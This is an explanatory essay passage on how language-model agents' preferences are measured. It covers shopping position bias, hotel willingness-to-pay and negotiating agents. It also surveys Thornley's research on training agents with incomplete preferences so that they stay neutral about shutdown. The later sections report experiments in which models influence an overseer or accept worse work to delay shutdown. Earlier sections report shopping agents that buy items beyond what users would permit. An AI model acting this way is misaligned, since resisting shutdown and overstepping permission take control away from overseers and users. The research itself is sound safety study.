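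### A shop with shuffled shelves

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated online shop to test what influences an assistant's choices. A model saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to put one in the basket. The prompt gave no requirements and asked for something that would suit "a typical person". The products were based on real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toilet paper to washing machines.

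For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned three labels ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a low-stock warning). Shuffling let them separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of the product itself, which are hard to tell apart in a real shop because good products tend to rise to the top of the page.

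They then fitted the conditional logit model to the purchases of three models, with price entering as a logarithm. A feature with coefficient $\beta$ is therefore worth multiplying the price by

$$e^{\beta/|\beta_{\text{price}}|}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row has a coefficient of 1.224 and price has one of −1.623, which gives $e^{0.754}$, or about 2.13. A seller in the top row could charge 113% more than in the bottom row and be equally likely to make the sale. The table gives the price changes that the fitted coefficients imply:

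| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

The models also favoured different columns. The coefficients imply that, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the one in the top left corner 37% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 would buy it 11% of the time. Claude would most often buy the product second from the left in the top row, at 27%.

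Some of these responses could help the user. A shop's endorsement or a large number of reviews may indicate quality, and people respond to both. Position carried no information in this experiment, though a model might have learned that it usually does. Other choices were mistakes regardless of the user's tastes. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

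Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. The bias also persisted when the models received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page.

Changes made by developers and sellers also shifted purchases. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and sales moved between products. In another experiment, a second model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying model, without inventing features. This raised the product's market share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, although only a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect. An economist who saw only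 the sales figures might have mistaken either shift for a change in consumers' tastes.

These models are several generations old, so their particular biases are a poor guide to those of current assistants. The prompt also didn't include the user's wishes, so the coefficients describe the models' defaults rather than how well the models serve someone who has said what they want.

### What a model would pay for a harbour view

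Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used the same kind of model to estimate willingness to pay, the price increase that exactly offsets a feature's appeal. They told three language models that a user relied on them for all decisions, then gave them 240 choices between two hotel rooms priced at 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The features and the human benchmark came from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

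| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in free mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models' choices put a lower monetary value on the view than people's choices did, and a much higher value on the club and free cancellation. Reusens and colleagues don't treat the human values as correct answers. Those values are averages for one hotel's guests, and the prompt included no information about the user, so no set of values was right.

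Llama's figure for the view illustrates the calculation. Before fitting the model, the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the view (half the rooms had it) and about 566 for the price. The fitted coefficients were 0.53 for the view and −1.17 for the price. The view therefore adds 0.53/0.5 = 1.06 logits, and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 1.17/566 = 0.00207 logits. Dividing 1.06 by 0.00207 gives about 512 Hong Kong dollars, which differs from the table only because of rounding.

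Llama also favoured the first room listed. Being second lowered a room's score by 1.98 logits, the equivalent of 957 dollars. Suppose a tester always listed the room with the view in the same place and left position out of the model. The fitted coefficient for the view would then absorb the position effect:

| Treatment of position | Logits credited to the view | Apparent willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
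| Included in the model | 1.06 | 512 |
| Left out, view always first | 1.06 + 1.98 = 3.04 | 1,469 |
| Left out, view always second | 1.06 − 1.98 = −0.92 | −445 |

In the last row, Llama's value for a harbour view appears to be minus 445 dollars. Reusens and colleagues avoided this error by placing the rooms at random and including position in the model. That protection would be missing on a booking site that always lists its best views first. Their estimates still depended somewhat on the order, since swapping the two rooms in every question raised GPT-4o's value for the view from 116 to 365 dollars.

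The models' valuations also depended on how the prompt described the amenities. The prompt explained that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails, and removing this explanation cut the value of access by almost half in all three models. Adding a sentence about celebrities' boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. The researchers warn that hotels could exploit this. But part of the effect is a reasonable response to information, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not. A test that added words but no new facts would isolate the rest.

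### When the assistant knows something about the user

Personas barely changed the consistency of most models in budget tests, but here they drastically changed which rooms the models chose. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, and Llama and GPT-4o did so in more than 95% of choices. Gemini's willingness to pay can't be calculated in this case because no feature ever outweighed a price difference.

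When the user was on a business trip paid for by their company, Gemini's estimated value for club access rose to 92,562 dollars, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. An estimate this large can come from reasonable behaviour, because willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient. If someone else pays, a sensible assistant should ignore the price, which moves the coefficient towards zero and makes the calculated value grow without limit. When the researchers also showed Gemini three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, it favoured higher prices for their own sake, which is harder to defend.

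Without a persona, three past choices of rooms with club access multiplied the value of that access by 6 to 10, depending on the model. That is a large inference from three purchases, since the user may have chosen those rooms for other features.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested subtler cues. It gave 12 models choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products, with cues that suggested either pleasure or practicality. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than an ordinary errand had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account raised them by 36%, even though the user kept any unspent balance either way.

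The cues reveal different things about the user. Someone who says they want a treat has expressed a wish, and the assistant should probably act on it. Another cue was the design of the shop, either a curated speciality page or a comparison page sorted by price. If the assistant responds to that cue, it lets the shop influence how much the user spends.

Without any cue, the models chose premium products nearly as often as after a pleasure cue. Practical cues therefore mostly moved them away from a default that favoured expensive products. A user who gives no cue may end up with a better and more expensive chef's knife than they would have picked.

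A theory of human choice predicts that the cues make a buyer less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues also tested this prediction on the models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. So even if a model shifts towards premium goods as people do, an economist can't assume that it will respond to a price rise as people do. Larger models and models that reasoned first were not reliably less affected by the cues.

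### Asking what someone else would pay

Some assistants first estimate how much each option is worth to the user, then choose the best one for its price. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences for flights, apartments or hotels. They asked either for the most the person would pay for an item, or for how much the price of a second offer would have to change for the person to value both offers equally.

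If the person has a dollar value $U$ for each item, the price increase that would make the better offer equal to the other should be the difference between the two offers' values after subtracting their prices. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $460 for flight Y, which costs $340. X would leave the person $100 better off and Y $120, so a $20 increase in Y's price should make them equal. If the model instead estimates that it would take a $50 increase, its three estimates conflict by $30.

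Ford and colleagues measured such conflicts by searching for the values that came closest to a model's answers. They asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers to question $c$ as $\bar Y_c$, and compared this with the answer $m_c(U)$ that a set of values would imply. The remaining error over $Q$ questions is

$$T = \min_U \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{c}\left(\bar Y_c - m_c(U)\right)^2}$$

In the example, the best fit assigns $390 to X and $470 to Y. Each of the three answers is then off by $10, so $T$ is $10. The method requires no assumption about how the person weighs price against legroom or any other feature, because every item gets its own value.

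| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The figures show $T$ as a share of the average listed price. The hotel figures are not directly comparable with the others. The flight questions covered 19 items, so the fit could adjust up to 19 values to match 38 answers. The hotel questions covered only three items, so the fit could adjust only three values to match 23 answers.

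Five of the models gave significantly inconsistent answers in all nine combinations of subject and described person, and Qwen did so in four. Qwen also had the largest error for hotels, so its lower count doesn't make it the most coherent model. Inconsistency is harder to detect when answers vary more.

Most of the conflict was between asking the model to value each flight separately and asking it to compare flights in pairs. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. An assistant using the same model could therefore book a different flight for the same user depending on which method it used.

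People are also inconsistent when they say what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask any people the same questions. Their results show that a model's answers don't describe one stable set of values, but they don't show whether the model does worse than the person it is buying for. Even consistent answers would not have shown that the model had understood that person.

### One goal, many sets of instructions

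Even when an assistant follows its instructions, the outcome depends on how well the user wrote them. Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota, in a study reported in *Agentic Interactions*. If the agents made no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus that rose with the money their agents gained, so they all had the same goal.

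The agents' results still varied at least as much as those of people who haggled in person. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

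This undermines the inference, which economists often make, that a buyer who pays more wanted the good more. If one buyer's agent in this experiment pays $20,500 for the car and another's pays $19,500, the difference could come only from the instructions on the two sides and the randomness of the model.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that instructions had less effect. Agents for 69 employees traded real belongings, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, when the median price was $12. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Imas and colleagues' participants wrote a full strategy and could rehearse it in simulations, whereas Anthropic tested one difference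 in bargaining style among people who had given a short interview.

### What the purchase says about the user

A purchase is evidence of the user's preferences only to the extent that the assistant would have bought something else for a user with different preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents ranked ten books for each participant after a five-minute chat, and their rankings matched the participant's own in 61% of pairs of books. If an economist thinks a reader is equally likely to prefer either of two books, seeing the agent's ranking should raise the probability that the reader prefers the higher-ranked one only from 50% to 61%. More rankings from the same agent may not help much, because the same misunderstanding can affect all of them.

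An economist can isolate the user's contribution by running the same model on the same page without the user's instructions. If the model buys the same toothpaste, the economist learns little new about the user from the purchase. If it buys a different one, the instructions changed the choice, although they may still express the user's wishes badly. Explicit requirements are easier to interpret. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never broke a stated budget or chose the wrong colour or brand, so a purchase that meets such a requirement reflects the user's request.

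Two purchases in Project Deal would mislead anyone who saw only the records. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls because its owner had told it to buy a gift for itself.

The standard inference also assumes that the buyer agreed to the purchase. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play a described shopper and decide whether an assistant could buy an item, had to ask first, or should not buy it. The 16 models tested often went further than these participants would have allowed. Some models bought items even after reporting that information the shopper needed was missing. The participants also disagreed about when the assistant could buy, so one user might welcome a purchase that another would have stopped.

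If the assistant asks before buying, the user makes a real choice, but a narrower one than the assistant made. Approving a $4 tube of toothpaste shows that the user would rather have it than keep the $4, but not that they prefer it to the seven other tubes on the page, which they may never have seen.

Keeping a product or staying with an assistant is also the user's own choice, but a user may not know what a better assistant would have achieved. In Project Deal, 28 participants were represented by a stronger model in one trial market and a weaker model in another. They ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them in each, and 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

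## Agents designed to have incomplete preferences

An assistant that has to put one of eight tubes of toothpaste in a basket will choose one even if it has no preference among them. Most of the evidence on language models' preferences comes from such forced choices, so those preferences look complete partly because the test requires a choice. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, and several co-authors want to design agents with incomplete preferences, in the hope that such agents won't stop people from switching them off. Checking whether this has worked requires a test that can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference.

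### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that is indifferent between A and B ranks them equally, while an agent with a preferential gap doesn't rank them against each other at all. Completeness allows indifference but rules out gaps. We can't distinguish indifference from a gap by observing a forced choice between A and B.

The small-improvement test adds a third option, A+, which is slightly better than A. An agent that is indifferent between A and B should choose A+ over B, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between A and B may still have no preference between A+ and B. In an example from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so when the mint has chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint.

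No single set of utilities with independent noise of a fixed size fits this pattern, because in such a model even odds between two options mean their utilities are equal.

| Choice | Observed | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Half and half | $u_A = u_B$ |
| A+ or B | Half and half | $u_{A+} = u_B$ |
| A+ or A | Always A+ | $u_{A+} > u_A$ |

The top two rows imply that all three utilities are equal, so the model predicts that the agent will choose A+ over A only half the time. Giving each option its own amount of noise, as Mazeika and colleagues did, doesn't change this prediction, because with normal noise, choosing two options equally often still implies that their average utilities are equal.

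The pattern also has explanations other than a gap. For example, an agent might use the ranking A+, A, B half the time and B, A+, A the other half. Each ranking is complete, and together they reproduce all three rows exactly. As with the cycles in moral dilemmas, asking several questions in one conversation might show whether the agent is switching between rankings.

The improvement may also be too small to detect. If A and A+ share the same noise and the improvement is worth 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the agent always chooses A+ over A but chooses it over B only 52.5% of the time. A tester would need about 1,600 answers before that rate was two standard errors from 50%. Large improvements make a better test, because they should produce a clear preference if A and B are nearly tied, but not if there is a preferential gap of the kind Thornley wants between them.

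Finally, the agent's indifference could fail to be transitive, for example because it doesn't notice small differences. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, exclude this by assuming that indifference is transitive. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which rationality conditions such tests need to reveal incompleteness. They also argue that the pattern isn't necessarily a problem for rational choice, and may be one only if the agent's preferences are complete.

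Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, model gaps in preferences directly by giving every option a lower and an upper utility. If A's utility ranges from 1 to 2, A+'s from 3 to 4 and B's from 0 to 5, the agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them, because B's range overlaps both. In a model like this, choosing A over B shows only that the agent doesn't prefer B, which is weaker than the usual inference from a purchase.

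### Making an agent neutral about shutdown

An agent that cares how its work turns out often has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it could achieve more by running for longer. A designer could try to give early and late shutdown equal utility, but if the agent's preferences are complete, any small improvement to the late-shutdown outcome would make the agent prefer it.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips would always choose ten over five if both trajectories lasted an hour, but would choose at random between five paperclips in an hour and a thousand in a day. Adding more paperclips to either trajectory, however many, is not supposed to make the agent prefer one length over the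 other.

Thornley defines preference only in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random, even if it chooses X 70% of the time. A random utility model would interpret the same 70% as a preference for X. Thornley's definition also makes a language model's preferences depend on the temperature, since no choice is random at temperature 0. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) considers a rival definition, on which an agent without a preference sticks with what it has, but rejects it partly because some choices have no obvious status quo.

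An agent that picks trajectory lengths at random might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that options in the real world rarely guarantee a length. They are lotteries, which give some probability to each of several lengths, and he argues that POST leads an agent to rank them by

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of lottery X if shutdown comes after length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. One of Cullen and colleagues' test prompts shows the effect:

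| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins | Sum without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 90%, 21 coins | 10%, 46 coins | 23.5 | 67 |
| Influence the overseer | 25%, 8 coins | 75%, 30 coins | 24.5 | 38 |

An agent that maximizes expected coins influences the overseer. A neutral agent doesn't, because doing so leaves it with fewer coins whenever shutdown comes.

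Thornley proves that neutrality follows from POST together with several other conditions. The most important is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between two options if it lacks a preference between them. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that breaks this condition to a person who decides by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. Doing so would be foolish, but the condition is close to neutrality itself, so the case for the proposal depends heavily on whether trained agents satisfy it.

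### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues first tested the idea on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

The agent plays the same grid many times in a row without being able to observe or remember its earlier runs. On run $i$, its reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

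$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length.

A series of two runs shows why random choice is best. On the second run, the multiplier is $0.9^{0.5}$, or 0.949, if the agent repeats its first length, and $0.9^{-0.5}$, or 1.054, if it switches. An agent with no memory can't switch deliberately. If it chooses the longer length on each run with probability $p$, it repeats its first choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is lowest when $p$ is one half. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy for any longer series also divides its choices evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible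 at each.

They use two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length $L$:

$$-\sum_l P(L=l)\log_2 P(L=l)$$

With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one, 0.47 for a 90:10 split and 1 for an even split. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

$$\sum_l P(L=l)\,\frac{E(C \mid L=l)}{\max E(C \mid L=l)}$$

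where $C$ is the value of the coins collected.

Agents trained in the ordinary way pressed the button almost every time. Agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time and then took the best coin they could reach. In another grid, the researchers left out the division by $m$, so that one length could yield more reward than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth from a tenth to ten times as much as the other. Developers would therefore need only a rough idea of what an agent can achieve at each length.

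But the researchers trained separate agents for each grid. One set of agents chose a long run with a 2-point coin over a long run with a 1-point coin, and chose at random between the better long run and a short one. Agents trained on another grid chose at random between the worse long run and a short one. No single agent faced all three choices, so the experiment didn't show that any one agent had a preferential gap.

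Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Training | Usefulness, training grids | Usefulness, new grids | Neutrality, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

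The new reward made agents more useful on unfamiliar grids, which the researchers attribute to randomness reducing overfitting. The neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that picked one length 79% of the time would score about 0.74.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on written versions of the grids. On 100 prompts like the one about the overseer, the ordinary version influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the neutral version 47%. The neutral version's result is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that had learned to answer at random would score about 50%. The prompt described influencing the overseer as the way to "maximise expected value", which may have encouraged the ordinary version to choose it.

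### Paying to delay shutdown

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives better evidence. It used two larger models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 2,048 training prompts about everyday work such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a short run and a long run, each with a better and a worse result. On 500 new prompts, the average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost never chose the worse result.

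The researchers then gave the models 500 choices in which accepting lower-quality work at every run length would make a longer run more likely. This trade always raised the expected score, so a model that maximized expected score would accept it.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Prompts where paying was likelier, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.620 | 0.297 | 59.4% | 0.6% |
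| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.418 | 0.227 | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Random answering can't explain these results, because both models ended well below 0.5. They had trained only on choices with guaranteed lengths, so some of what they learned carried over to lotteries. But neutrality requires an agent never to pay, and Qwen still paid with an average probability of 0.30. Under Thornley's definition, this means Qwen lacked a preference between paying and not paying, when it should have preferred not to pay.

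Other tests suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen tended to delay shutdown when this improved its work at every length, as a neutral agent should. Llama tended not to delay it even then, which suggests that it had learned to avoid influencing shutdown. This behavior might be just as safe, but it isn't the preference the researchers were trying to train.

Neutrality can also reduce how much good an agent does. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent can often do more good in a longer run. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100, yet gets a perfect usefulness score. The loss grows with the long run's yield, but the score stays the same. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They accept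 this because an agent that always chose the longer run would have the kind of preference that could lead it to resist shutdown.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Many AI safety researchers have argued that capable agents will develop complete and transitive preferences, because otherwise other agents could exploit them. If so, training might create preferential gaps that the agent later removes. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains an argument for completeness. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and also between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A.

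1. The agent has A, and a trader offers B in exchange. Since the agent doesn't prefer A, accepting isn't irrational.
2. The trader offers A− in exchange for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so accepting isn't irrational this time either.
3. The agent now has A−, although it prefers A and could have kept it for free.

Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to end up paying for something one could have kept for free. He also assumes that a series of choices can be irrational only if at least one of the choices is irrational or the agent's preferences or beliefs already were. Neither trade was irrational on its own, so he concludes that the agent's preferential gap is irrational.

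This pump is less reliable than one that uses cyclic preferences, because the agent may refuse either trade. An agent that picks at random accepts both a quarter of the time. But for the agents Thornley proposes, the possible loss has no natural limit. A person with a gap between pistachio and mint will refuse to trade once the mint is bad enough, whereas these agents' gaps are supposed to persist however much worse one option gets. In principle, a trader could keep swapping the agent's long run for a short one and back again, making the long run worse each time.

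### Remembering what one has turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. An agent can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If it has traded A for B, it refuses to trade B for A−, which is worse than the A it gave up. It keeps B, which it doesn't rank below A, and its preferences remain incomplete.

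Gustafsson objects that a rational agent's preferences between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies in a 2025 paper that the objection matters little to an engineer, who mainly needs to know whether developers can train an agent to make a plan and stick to it. He sees no reason why they couldn't.

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that preferential gaps make agents follow plans worse than an available alternative. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes this with several theorems. Roughly, the agent chooses a plan that no available plan beats and then keeps to it. This protects an agent with gaps from the pump above, provided it knows which plans are available.

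However, the more options an agent has turned down under this protective rule, the more it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Suppose an agent turns down a long run worth 9 for a short run worth 4. If someone then offers it a long run worth 8, the rule makes it refuse every time, just as if it preferred the short run. An agent that started by choosing the long run would similarly refuse some shorter ones, which is the kind of behaviour the gaps were meant to prevent.

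Petersen's approach makes the agent settle on a plan at the start. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the gaps disappear immediately rather than gradually. One reply is that if the agent's first choice is random, its later behaviour won't systematically favour running for longer. That helps with a large number of agents, but does little to help someone switch off an agent that happened to choose the longer run.

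This problem may matter less in practice, because the pump works by offering guaranteed lengths, while real options usually leave some chance of each length. The sum above gives a single number to each option when the options share the same possible lengths, so Thornley expects his agents to have complete preferences once they are deployed. Their safety would then depend mainly on whether they ignore the probability of shutdown, which the experiments with Qwen and Llama tested.

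Even if incomplete preferences can survive, training may not favour them. An agent that always chooses the more productive run will outperform a neutral one in most jobs, so developers who reward only results would tend to remove neutrality. This training pressure seems a more serious threat than money pumps, because it doesn't require a trader who knows the agent's preferences.

### Utility functions over whole histories

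Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. The function can assign 1 to every history that the agent's way of choosing could produce and 0 to every other. The job candidate who pays $60 to end up with the same contract then counts as a maximizer, because the history with those payments has utility 1. An agent that picks at random between short and long runs also counts as one.

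We therefore can't learn anything about an agent from the fact that it avoids exploitation unless we limit what its utility can depend on. Capable agents need resources such as money and time to achieve almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to avoid waste. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete, because an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid waste if it remembers the options it turned down.

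Economists avoid the problem by deciding in advance what counts as an option. In a budget test, utility depends on the quantities in the bundle, not the order of the shopping trips. Similarly, Thornley's agents have incomplete preferences over trajectories only because he leaves the random choice out of the description of what they get.

### Which axioms a designer can choose

Completeness usually results from a decision by the tester or the designer. A forced-choice test makes the agent pick from every pair, and training a model to satisfy GARP, as Andrews proposes, pushes its choices towards a single utility function. Thornley's reward pushes choices away from one. A tester can treat completeness as a finding only if the test could have revealed a gap in the agent's preferences, for example by checking whether large improvements change its choices.

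So far, transitivity has mostly been observed in models rather than designed into them. Chawla and colleagues found cycles in models' choices in moral dilemmas, while models choosing between portfolios showed almost none, and neither result was intended. Thornley considers transitivity simple enough to train, which is plausible, though it often fails in models whose developers weren't aiming for it. Whether an agent always prefers more of a good thing also has to be tested, as the failures on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders show.

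Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models weight outcomes by their probabilities, whereas Thornley does not want his agents to weight shutdown times this way. Researchers can tell only from an agent's choices whether training has achieved this.
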